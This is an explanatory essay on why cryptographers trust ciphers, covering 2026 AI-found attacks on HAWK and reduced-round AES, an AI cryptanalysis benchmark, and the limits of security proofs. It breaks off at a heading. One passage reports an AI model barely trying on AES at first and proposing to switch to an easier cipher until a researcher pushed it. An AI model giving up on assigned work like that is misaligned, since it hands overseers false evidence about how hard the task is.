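A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. It is secure if nobody can find a collision, which is two different files with the same fingerprint. The Internet relies on a handful of these algorithms, so a practical attack on one would work against every product that uses it.

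Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are secure. Cryptographers trust them mainly because many experts have tried for years to break them and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on who has tried, and in 2026 AI systems began trying to break them too.

### Why failed attacks build trust

Following Kerckhoffs's principle, designers publish everything about a cipher except the key, so anyone can study and attack it. NIST chooses American standards through open competitions lasting several years, during which rival teams and others try to break the candidates. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) asked the public on NIST's behalf to keep attacking the current candidates, because earlier attacks had helped NIST choose standards and helped designers correct mistakes.

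The main reward for breaking a famous cipher is reputation, which can make a career. Some sponsors also pay. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a contest that the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran in 2023–24. It offered $10,000 for each of the harder keys to McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978.

Cryptanalysts (people who study how to break ciphers) also attack weakened versions of ciphers, because attacks on complete ones nearly always fail and teach them little. Most ciphers repeat one scrambling step, called a round, and get harder to break with each repetition. Cryptanalysts remove rounds until an attack works, then try to extend it to more rounds. The gap between the best known attack and one that would break the full cipher is called the security margin. Like the halfway results on AISI's simulated network, it gives owners a warning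 that a record of complete breaks would not.

### The margin of AES-128

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, is the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Each round replaces all 16 bytes of the message block using a fixed table called an S-box, rearranges them, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with part of the key.

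The best known attack on five rounds of AES takes about 2^16 (65,536) operations, according to *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026). Six rounds take about 2^40, and seven about 2^99. A machine that did a trillion operations a second would finish the six-round attack in about a second and the seven-round attack in about 20 billion years. The best attacks on all ten rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key, according to *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini). They still take about 2^126 operations.

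The number of untouched rounds is a crude measure, as four of the ciphers that Fluri and colleagues list show.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Cost of that attack | Cost of trying every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^99 | 2^128 |
| ChaCha | 7 of 20 | 2^148 | 2^256 |
| PRESENT-80 | 29 of 31 | 2^79 | 2^80 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 of 22 | 2^61 | 2^64 |

The attack on PRESENT covers 29 of the cipher's 31 rounds, but it is only about twice as fast as trying every key, and it needs the encryption of about 95% of all possible message blocks. A buyer should therefore ask how much computation and data the best attack needs, as well as how many rounds it covers.

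### Attacks that the public didn't know

The margin also depends on which attacks have been published. In the 1970s the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 16-round cipher that IBM designed with advice from the NSA. The designers didn't explain how they chose its S-boxes, and some outsiders suspected a deliberate weakness.

Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses pairs of messages with a particular difference, has them encrypted, and tracks how the difference spreads through the cipher's rounds. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, which reveals parts of the key. The method broke several ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Breaking all 16 rounds required about 2^47 chosen messages, and many small changes to the S-boxes would have made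 DES much weaker.

Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, explained in 1994 that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974, had hardened DES against it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. For about 16 years, a few people had a method that public researchers lacked. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, was very weak against this method, so the NSA could presumably have broken it as soon as it appeared.

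The DES designers' secret knowledge was also incomplete. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, which they had apparently not optimized DES to resist, and a year later he used it to recover a key in 50 days. Critics had complained from the start that the 56-bit key was too short, and in 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 found a key in 56 hours by trying one after another.

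The NSA also found a flaw in its first standard hash function, from 1993, before the public did. Two years later, the agency replaced the function with SHA-1, which differs by one small operation, but didn't publish the flaw that this change fixed. In 1998, French researchers published an attack that worked far better on the old version than on SHA-1. The public was three years behind, compared with 16 in the earlier case, but two cases don't show that the gap is closing.

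In 2003 the US government approved AES for protecting classified information, which is some indirect evidence that the NSA knew of no practical attack on it. If the NSA had known of one, allowing this use would have been a serious risk, because another country might have found the same attack.

### Slow declines and sudden collapses

Published attacks on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 improved gradually, which gave users years of warning. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. By 1996 researchers had found collisions in its main building block, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in the complete function. In 2005 Wang's group showed that finding a SHA-1 collision should take about 2^69 operations instead of the expected 2^80. A team of Dutch and Google researchers computed the first one in 2017.

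Many users kept using MD5 despite the public break in 2004. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spy software that used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. Its makers had a variant of the collision attack that nobody had published. Anyone still using MD5 had no safety margin left against collisions, and some attackers were better at exploiting this than academics were.

The breaks of Rainbow and SIKE came with less warning. Both were candidates in NIST's competition for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Rainbow dated from 2005 and was a finalist. Ward Beullens had already weakened it in an earlier paper, and in February 2022 he showed how to recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop.

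In July 2022, only weeks after NIST had moved SIKE to a fourth round of evaluation, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Larger keys would not have made SIKE secure, because the attack's running time grows only slowly with key size. The attack relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before the idea behind SIKE. Many people had studied SIKE, but apparently none of them had connected it with that theorem.

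### HAWK

HAWK is a post-quantum digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a secret key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. On 14 May 2026, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* that HAWK had survived another 18 months of evaluation. NIST still had doubts, and called HAWK's security assumptions "relatively novel" in a statement quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (Mattsson and Apon, 2026).

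The scheme uses a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the grid by a set of long, awkwardly angled directions. The secret key lets its owner recover the short, perpendicular ones. An attacker without it has to search for very short vectors, which are steps between nearby grid points. By a common estimate, one such search takes 2^(0.292*β*) operations, where *β* is the number of dimensions searched at once, so halving *β* halves the exponent.

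van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had proved that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the grid could at least halve the dimension of the problem, which would halve the number of security bits. They didn't have such a symmetry. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to calculate one from the public key. The symmetry appears as a shortest vector in a second grid with half as many dimensions, and a known method finds it there using searches in only slightly more than half of those.

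Straznickas and Weis give these figures for the computation required in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The total is the computation for one search, under a more detailed estimate, multiplied by the number of searches.

| Version | Dimensions per search | Cost per search, simple estimate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a challenge version | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | – |
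| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → at most 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → at most 2^182 |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the drop for HAWK-256 as 2^64 to 2^38, which is slightly larger than the drop given in the paper. Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack and recovered two HAWK-256 secret keys, each within a few hours on one 96-core server. Breaking HAWK-512 would still take 2^108 operations, far more than anyone can perform, but it no longer has the strength its designers claimed. Doubling the key size would restore that strength but remove much of the scheme's appeal, which was its small size and speed.

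The discovery took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organizing the work. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another later made it work.

A separate AI attack came to light the same week. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a consultant's analysis, describes the anonymous paper, dated 17 July, that presented it. The paper's author, Hengyi Luo, later wrote on NIST's public forum that GPT-5.6 had produced the attack with minimal human guidance. The attack is weaker than the Mythos attack because it needs searches in about 3*n*/4 dimensions rather than *n*/2, where *n* is the number in the HAWK version's name. But it uses different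 mathematics, so HAWK's designers could not have attributed the discovery to one lucky run by one company's model.

A third claim, made in June in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), was wrong. The paper described an attack that would need only slowly increasing computation as the key size grew, if four mathematical assumptions held. Saarinen tested the attack with AI help over about two days. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a tiny version of the problem and in none of 51 on a version twice the size, and he traced the failure to one of the assumptions. Public review produces false alarms as well as missing real attacks, and AI can help find both kinds of error.

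Straznickas and Weis's result appeared on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and HAWK's team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. The team had more than those 17 hours to decide, because Anthropic had sent it the attack in June.

HAWK's designers had the tools to find the weakness themselves. Their team included Léo Ducas, who wrote the lattice method that the attack relies on, and Ludo Pulles, who co-wrote the paper about symmetries. In the terms of the 100-flaw example, the weakness was a slow flaw rather than a hidden one. Expert review missed it because nobody had worked through that combination of known results.

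### A model that didn't want to try

Anthropic's other result, on seven rounds of AES, improves a line of attack that began in 2008. The basic version works like this:

1. The attacker takes 256 messages that differ in only one byte and considers what four middle rounds do to them. One byte of the output could in principle take 2^2048 different sequences of values, but AES can produce at most 2^200 of them.
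2. He calculates the possible sequences in advance and stores them in a table.
3. He gets real messages encrypted, guesses the nine key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds, and looks up the resulting sequence. If it is in the table, the guess is probably right.

A table of 2^200 entries is useless against a cipher with only 2^128 keys, but later researchers shrank it, reducing the work needed to attack AES-128 to 2^116 in 2010 and 2^99 in 2013. Mythos Preview then found a fingerprint of the sequence that stays the same whatever the value of one of the nine key bytes, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte. Nasr and Carlini put the work now needed at 2^89.3 to 2^91.4, about 200 to 800 times less than before.

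This speeds up a part of the attack that wasn't the main obstacle. The attacker still has to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of his choice, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. When data is counted as well as computing time, a rebalanced version of the attack lowers the total only from 2^99 to 2^96.3, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. The most rounds anyone can attack is still seven.

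How Mythos Preview reached this result matters to anyone who relies on AI testers. It hardly tried in its first runs, one of which ended with the conclusion that "there's nothing easy to find" in the world's most studied block cipher. An Anthropic researcher told the model that models tend to give up because they think the task is impossible. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. When the researcher moved it on to seven, it first looked for simple attacks and then proposed switching to another cipher. He rejected both approaches. After three days it had the main idea, and by the end it had written about a billion tokens.

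In the first runs, the model was mostly repeating AES's reputation, which it had learned from people. If the researcher had stopped there, the failure of those runs would have looked like new evidence for the cipher's security. German cryptologists had likewise relied on reputation when they made little effort against Britain's Typex because it resembled Enigma.

Checking the result took longer than finding it. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2^89 operations, so two researchers spent nearly a month testing its parts and running the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. Other evidence suggests that the idea is sound. On 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* to a public archive. The paper improves the same 2013 attack by using the same algebra in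 the S-box. They write that the usefulness of this property had "surprisingly remained unexamined".

### A benchmark of real ciphers

Fluri and colleagues, who include Anthropic researchers, used CryptanalysisBench to measure how well AI models break a range of cryptographic designs. The benchmark has 191 tasks, mostly based on candidates from four NIST competitions. Forty-nine have known practical breaks. They found no practical published attack for the other 142, so they added easy, medium and hard versions with fewer rounds or smaller keys.

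A model gets the source code and has two hours to submit a program that achieves a defined goal, such as recovering a key or forging a message, against a separate program that holds the secrets. The organizers rerun each attack with new secrets. If a random guess would be right half the time, the attack has to win at least 17 of 20 games, which guessing would do only about once in a thousand tries.

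| Model | Known breaks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 14% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 22% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 17% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 19% | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86% | 36% | 24% | 17% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 96% | 49% | 31% | 23% | 16% |

In the two-hour runs, the models broke 14 designs at full strength (last column), but ten of those attacks exploited programming errors in the sample code and two exploited gaps in the written specification. Only two used a flaw in the design itself. One of these was in KINDI, where Mythos 5 also exposed an error in the published security proof.

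The other flaw was in SpoC, a candidate cipher for small devices. When SpoC encrypts an empty message with no accompanying data, it skips its initial scrambling. An attacker can combine the result with one other encryption to work out the cipher's whole internal state, then run the scrambling backward to get the key. Earlier public attacks had achieved much less. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack separately, using the same two requests.

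Like planted flaws, the 49 known breaks also show how often a tester misses one that is there. Mythos 5 missed 14% of them in two hours and 4% in 16. Suppose a designer thinks there is an even chance that a new scheme contains a break of similar difficulty. That chance falls to about 13% if Mythos 5 finds nothing in two hours, and to about 4% if it still finds nothing after 16. In most cases where the extra time helped, the model had already spotted the weakness and only needed longer to build the attack.

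Those figures are probably too optimistic, since the models may remember published attacks from their training. Fluri and colleagues tested this on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme for which researchers published an efficient attack in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Several models recovered the secret by simpler methods when they had plenty of data, but none rediscovered the published attack or succeeded with as little data as it needs. So a model's failure to find an attack is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody knows yet than about known ones.

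Skill has risen quickly all the same. Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes, while Sonnet 5 broke 37.

### Messy ciphers and tidy mathematics

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that he thinks symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, are sturdier than public-key schemes. Designers of symmetric ciphers can make the scrambling as messy as they like, but a public-key scheme needs a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse without the secret key. Only a few mathematical problems have that structure, and Green thinks too few people have studied them for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain to be found.

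Green stresses that the HAWK attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly applies known tools more thoroughly. He finds the AES result much less interesting. He also thinks the timing is lucky, because the world is choosing new public-key standards just as a powerful new way of testing them has become available.

The 2026 results mostly support him. Two attacks by the same model, at about the same price, removed much of HAWK's claimed strength but had little effect on AES. But MD5 and SHA-1 were messy designs too, and researchers broke both. Messiness protects a cipher less if few people have tried to analyze it. LEA, an internationally standardized cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can recover a 13-round key from fewer than 2^30 messages in under an hour on a desktop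 computer. The full cipher has 11 more rounds, and the work is preliminary, but it shows that researchers had measured LEA's security margin much less carefully than that of AES.

Researchers have studied McEliece for almost half a century and were still finding new attacks in August 2026. Saarinen lists five recent ones. Most would need more than 2^256 operations against the version meant for real use, and the newest depends on a conjecture that its inventors could not test end to end. With AI help, he also found an attack on McEliece keys with certain unusual settings and solved five keys from the expired contest. The contest numbers its keys by the difficulty of a simple brute-force search. Number 83 was the highest anyone had solved by the deadline in May 2024, and Saarinen solved number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The unclaimed prizes had shown that nobody in the contest knew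 this method, but they had not shown that the keys were hard to solve.

### What a year of scrutiny is worth

Cryptographers often state a cipher's record in years, but years are a poor measure when the amount of effort spent attacking it changes. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software, *t*/(*t* + *x*), roughly estimates the chance that a design that has survived *t* years will survive another *x*. AES has been public for about 28 years, and HAWK had been public for about three and a half when the attack on it appeared.

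| Design | Chance of surviving one more ordinary year | Chance if that year brings ten times the scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 97% | 74% |
| HAWK, before July 2026 | 78% | 26% |

The factor of ten is only an example, and 74% is surely too low for AES, whose security margin is a separate reason for confidence. But the table shows why faster scrutiny threatens young designs most. It can also make them trustworthy sooner, because surviving one such year would count as much as surviving ten ordinary years did before.

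The years a scheme has survived public attack help predict its security only if later attackers use the same methods as earlier ones. People who knew Kani's theorem did very little work on SIKE during its 11 years, so those years were almost no evidence that it could resist the attack based on that theorem. A designer can't use years of survival to judge resistance to a method nobody has tried, but can ask which kinds of expert have attacked the scheme, whether AI systems have attacked it with enough time and prompting, and how much the best attack improved as a result.

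How long the protection has to last also matters. A signature scheme can fail without much harm if its users replace it before anyone can forge signatures. Replacing a cipher doesn't protect messages already sent, because an eavesdropper can record them today and keep them until a better attack exists. A hospital that wants its records to stay private for 30 years needs a cipher that will withstand the attackers of the 2050s.

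## Proofs that breaking a scheme means solving a hard problem

The one-time pad is a cipher proven to keep a hospital's records private from any future attacker, whatever their methods, but it is so inconvenient that hardly anyone uses it. Most other security proofs are weaker. They show only that anyone who can break a scheme could also solve a particular mathematical problem, which nobody is known to be able to do.

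### A cipher that unlimited computing cannot break

To use a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a key of random letters as long as the message. The sender adds each key letter to the matching message letter, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and starting again after Z. The receiver subtracts the key to get the message back, and both then destroy the key.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts QFQBTP. The key QMXBRF turns this into ATTACK, and the key NBLXGM turns it into DEFEND. Every other six-letter text also has exactly one key that produces it, and all 309 million keys were equally likely. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every key, but he gets a list of every possible six-letter text and no reason to prefer one.

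In symbols, a message *m* of *n* letters produces a given ciphertext *c* with probability P(*c* | *m*) = 26^(−*n*), whatever the message is. The overall probability P(*c*) is therefore the same number, and Bayes's rule gives

P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*) × P(*c* | *m*) / P(*c*) = P(*m*).

Once the attacker knows the message's length, seeing the ciphertext doesn't change how likely each message is. The length alone lets him rule out RETREAT, which has seven letters.

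Perfect secrecy requires a random key as long as the data. A hospital with a terabyte of records would have to deliver and store a terabyte of key in secret, while an AES-128 key takes 16 bytes. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no design can avoid this requirement. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, an attacker who tries every key on a ciphertext can rule out the messages that never appear.

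If someone uses the same one-time pad key for two messages, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages, from which a codebreaker can often work out both messages. Soviet officials reused pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read some of the messages.

The proof also covers only secrecy. Even a proof that covers every attacker rules out only the kind of harm it defines, and this one doesn't rule out tampering. An attacker who knows that the message is ATTACK can add the difference between DEFEND and ATTACK to the ciphertext, and the receiver will decrypt it as DEFEND.

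### Turning an attacker into a solver

A practical cipher stretches a short key into a long string that looks random, then uses the string as a pad. One common way to generate the string is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES and join the results. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key, so no proof can show that the cipher is secure against him. But a security reduction can show that it is secure against attackers with limited computing power, assuming no feasible computation can distinguish the generated strings from truly random ones.

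A security proof starts with a definition of security as a game. A referee picks a secret key. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, and the referee tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt. The attacker sees the ciphertext and says which message was encrypted. Random guessing wins half the time. If the attacker wins with probability 1/2 + *ε*, his advantage is *ε*. The cipher is secure if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible advantage. In stricter games, the attacker can also ask the referee to encrypt other messages, or to decrypt any ciphertext except the one he is being tested on.

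Suppose somebody has a program that breaks the scheme. The reduction uses this program to build a solver for the supposedly hard problem. The solver receives a string and must decide whether it was generated or is truly random.

1. The solver starts the attacker's program and lets it choose two messages.
2. It tosses a coin, encrypts one of them with the string it received, and gives the program the result.
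3. If the program names the right message, the solver answers "generated". Otherwise it answers "random".

If the string is truly random, the program is attacking a real one-time pad, so it is right exactly half the time. If the string is generated, the program is attacking the scheme itself and is right with probability 1/2 + *ε*. If *ε* is 10%, the solver answers "generated" for 60% of generated strings and 50% of random ones. A few hundred strings from the same source would then be enough to tell, with near certainty, which kind they were. So the program can have such an advantage only if generated strings can be distinguished from random ones.

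The solver runs the attacker as a black box, without using any knowledge of how it chooses its answer, so the argument also covers methods that nobody has invented, which no test result can do. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, considers this essential because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and usually does something the designer didn't foresee. In his view, designers may make assumptions about an attacker's computing ability but never about its strategy.

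### How much security the conversion loses

In the example, the solver needs hardly more computing than the attacker and has the same advantage. Many reductions are less efficient. Suppose the attacker does *t* operations and succeeds with probability *ε*, and the solver built from him does *t*′ operations and succeeds with probability *ε*′. The loss factor *L* is how many times more work the solver needs per success:

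*t*′/*ε*′ = *L* × *t*/*ε*.

If every solver needs at least 2^*k* operations per success, then

*t*/*ε* ≥ 2^*k* / *L*.

With *k* = 128 and *L* = 2^40, the right-hand side is 2^88. The problem has 128 bits of security, but the proof guarantees only 88 for the scheme.

A loss this large can come just from having many users. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, point out that the classic definitions for encryption and signatures considered a single user, while a real attacker may be satisfied with breaking any one of *n* users. A single-user proof is typically extended to *n* users by having the solver hide its problem in one randomly chosen user's key and generate the other keys itself. The solver succeeds only if the attacker breaks that user, which has a 1/*n* chance, so the loss factor is *n*.

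The table starts from a 128-bit problem. The last column gives the time for 2^128/*L* operations on a million machines that each do a trillion operations a second.

| Keys in use | Loss factor | Bits proved | Time on a million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 128 | 11 trillion years |
| about a million | 2^20 | 108 | 10 million years |
| about a billion | 2^30 | 98 | 10,000 years |
| about a trillion | 2^40 | 88 | 10 years |

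A scheme with a proof of 88 bits may be stronger than the proof shows, but sometimes an attack with about 2^88 operations does exist. Suppose an attacker records the same standard greeting encrypted under 2^40 different 128-bit keys. He can encrypt the greeting under trial keys and compare each result with the whole collection. He should find one of the keys after about 2^88 trials. A designer who wants 128 proved bits despite a 40-bit loss in the proof needs a 168-bit problem. That usually means longer keys and slower software, so designers may be tempted to cite the proof but keep the short keys.

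### What the proof takes for granted

Koblitz and Menezes divide a security proof into a description of the scheme, a definition of the attacker, a set of assumptions and the argument itself, and they give examples of failures in each. A proof can be correct even if the problem it relies on turns out to be easy, as happened with SIKE. In one case they describe, designers based an encryption scheme on a new problem about quadratic equations and claimed at least 80 bits of security. Other researchers solved the problem and recovered the private keys for two proposed versions in 5 and 30 minutes.

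An attacker may also succeed in a way that the game's definition of winning doesn't include. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 researchers proved that this "four-way handshake" keeps the key secret and confirms who is at each end. Nobody found a weakness in the handshake for 14 years after its introduction, until *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) described an attack known as KRACK.

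The phone encrypts each packet with a string generated from the key and a packet counter, so the counter must never repeat under the same key. The phone installs the key and resets the counter when it receives the third message. If the router gets no reply, it resends that message, and the phone reinstalls the key and resets the counter again. An attacker between the phone and the router can cause this by blocking the reply. The phone then encrypts new packets with strings it has already used, which is the old mistake of using a one-time pad twice. Worse, some Linux and Android devices switched to an all-zero key.

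KRACK doesn't contradict the proofs. The attacker never learns the agreed key and can't impersonate the phone or the router in the handshake, so he loses the game that the proofs use to define security. The proofs didn't cover when a device installs the key. Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, which protected them from this version of the attack, but a related attack worked on them. Vanhoef and his co-author Frank Piessens later found ways around their own first countermeasures. Other researchers then built a fuller model that allows for repeated counters and proved that an improved set of countermeasures works.

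TLS, which protects web traffic, went through this cycle twice. Hugo Krawczyk proved in 2001 that its way of combining encryption with a check against tampering was secure, but he left out the padding that fills the last block of a message. In 2003 attackers recovered text by observing whether a server rejected a message for bad padding or for failing the check. A revised TLS made the two rejections take almost the same time. In 2011 researchers proved the revised version secure if all errors look alike to the attacker, but in 2013 others exploited the small timing difference that remained. The 2011 model was useful because it covered the 2003 attack, but it gave little protection against the 2013 one.

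### An ideal part in place of a real one

Cryptographers often replace a real component with an ideal one to make a proof manageable. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, with coordinates *x* and *y*, and they calculate a shared key from the points. Both screens then show a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. This check is meant to expose an intruder who has swapped the points on the way.

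Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of this method in 2009. He treated each point as a single abstract object and assumed that the six digits depended on all of it, but in real devices they depended only on *x*. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an intruder could change both *y* values to zero without changing the *x* values. The numbers on the screens still match, and there is a 25% chance that both devices end up with a shared key of zero, which the intruder knows. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations, and companies ship enough Bluetooth products each year for half the world's population.

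A tester could have found this difference by comparing the proof with the specification line by line, without any new mathematics. Lindell's version of the protocol would have detected the intruder nearly every time.

### Errors in the argument itself

OCB2, published in 2004, is a method for encrypting long messages with a cipher such as AES while also protecting them from tampering. It was very fast and became part of an international standard in 2009. According to its security proof, anyone who broke OCB2 would also have found a weakness in AES.

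In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* how to break OCB2 without breaking AES. The attacker needs one encrypted message of two blocks, whose first block has a particular known value. He discards the second block, flips certain bits in the first, and calculates a new authentication tag from the second block's plain and encrypted forms. The receiver always accepts the forgery, whichever block cipher OCB2 uses. Within weeks, others had extended the attack to reading encrypted messages, as described in a combined paper by Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019).

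The proof joined two results incorrectly. Phillip Rogaway, who designed OCB2, had shown that it would be secure with an ideal building block, and that its actual building block was secure as long as nobody used both of the block's modes for the same position in the same message. But when a receiver decrypts a shortened message, OCB2 can use one mode at a position where the sender used the other. The original paper stated the rule, but for 14 years nobody noticed that OCB2 broke it.

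Cryptographers had studied OCB2 during that time, but their belief in the proof seems to have affected where they looked. Inoue and Minematsu were rereading it for educational purposes when they noticed a small flaw in its proof. They believed in OCB2 so firmly that they first tried several times to repair the proof. In a talk about the discovery, *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, Minematsu (2018) concluded that active checking by third parties matters even more than the quality of the proof. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he thought OCB2's successor, OCB3, seemed safe. The attack doesn't work on OCB3, but researchers later found a smaller gap in its proof that matters when a system uses unusually short message numbers.

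AI systems can now help with this checking. KINDI, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, lets two parties agree on a secret key. In such schemes, the receiver normally re-encrypts the decrypted result and compares it with the ciphertext received, which exposes a ciphertext that someone has altered. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time. They justified this with a lemma (a small theorem used within a larger proof) that only one ciphertext could decrypt to any given key.

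The lemma is false, because a slightly altered ciphertext can decrypt to the same key. Fluri and colleagues report that Claude Mythos 5 used this in its attack. It sent altered ciphertexts and worked out the secret key from how the receiver's decryption reacted. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published the error in the lemma before.

KINDI's designers had dropped a safeguard because the proof appeared to make it unnecessary. Krawczyk had done much the same when he omitted a check on the other party's public key from his variant of an older key-agreement protocol. His proof had flaws too, and some versions of the protocol were vulnerable to the attack that the check was meant to prevent. Keeping such a check makes a protocol slightly slower but still gives some protection if the proof is wrong.

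### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, have criticized such proofs since 2004. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. They would rather call the proofs "arguments", because people accept a theorem without question and the word "proof" discourages outsiders from reading the details, even though an argument about security needs that scrutiny.

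Goldreich replied that the criticism was "utterly wrong" and compared it unfavorably to postmodernism. His main argument was that cryptography needs rigor more than other fields do, because attackers look for situations the designer didn't imagine. The designer's intuition is of little use, since the attacker's is what matters. He also addressed the objection that anyone willing to assume a problem is hard might as well assume the whole scheme is secure. He argued that a simple assumption is easier to judge. People can form a reasonable opinion on whether a calculation is hard to reverse, but hardly anyone can do so for a complicated protocol with several parties who distrust each other.

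Another cryptographer, Jonathan Katz, described the rejection of proofs for falling short of pure mathematics as "snobbery at its purest". Koblitz and Menezes quote this with approval in their 2019 survey. They accept that proofs force designers to be precise, can reveal a weakness when the argument fails, and let testers concentrate on attacks the theorem doesn't rule out. They add, citing Brian Snow, that attackers can also use a proof to avoid wasting effort on the attacks it rules out.

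The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Like Koblitz and Menezes, Goldreich dislikes the term "provable security" and wants every assumption stated clearly. He is right that the failures don't support a return to intuition. Cryptographers had also judged OCB2 secure by intuition, and a careful reading of the proof exposed the flaw and showed how to repair it with one extra simple operation. Koblitz and Menezes are right to criticize how people use the results. For example, Krawczyk told users of TLS that current implementations were safe, which his theorem didn't show.

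A collection of famous breaks can't show how much a proof reduces the risk of a break. That would require comparing how often attackers break schemes that have proofs with how often they break similar schemes that don't. Lindell defended his Bluetooth proof by pointing out that people had often found flaws in unproven protocols, sometimes many years after their release. That is a fair point, and the later break of Bluetooth doesn't refute it.

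### One problem in place of every attack

Nobody has proved that the problems behind these reductions are hard. Doing so would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Cryptographers believe the problems are hard because people have tried and failed to solve them, which is the same kind of evidence that supports AES. If a reduction's proof is correct and its game matches the real system, a stronger attacker with an unknown method can break the scheme only if that method also solves the underlying problem.

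Such a proof is real progress when the problem is simple and many schemes depend on it. Each failed attempt to solve the problem is then evidence for the security of all those schemes, so researchers don't have to attack each one separately. But if someone solves it, all of the schemes may become insecure.

The benefit shrinks when designers invent a new problem to make a particular proof work. The proof then assumes that the new problem is hard, and Koblitz and Menezes say that some of these assumptions are little more than disguised claims that the scheme is secure. They also explain that few people test them because researchers gain little by doing so. A researcher who solves such a problem may have shown only that one proof is worthless, not that the scheme is broken, and its designers can quickly publish another proof based on a slightly different problem.

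In 2013, researchers proposed a new tool called a multilinear map, and others quickly used it to design protocols for many tasks. Four versions of the assumption behind it turned out to be false. A scheme whose proof relies on a two-year-old problem can therefore deserve less trust than AES, which has no such proof but has withstood decades of public attack.

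## Proofs that code matches its specification

A security reduction covers a scheme's design, but programmers can still make mistakes when they turn the design into code. Formal verification guards against these mistakes by proving that code or a design meets a specification, which states exactly what the program may do. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The proof can cover all possible inputs, while testers can try only some of them.

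### An operating-system kernel with a proof

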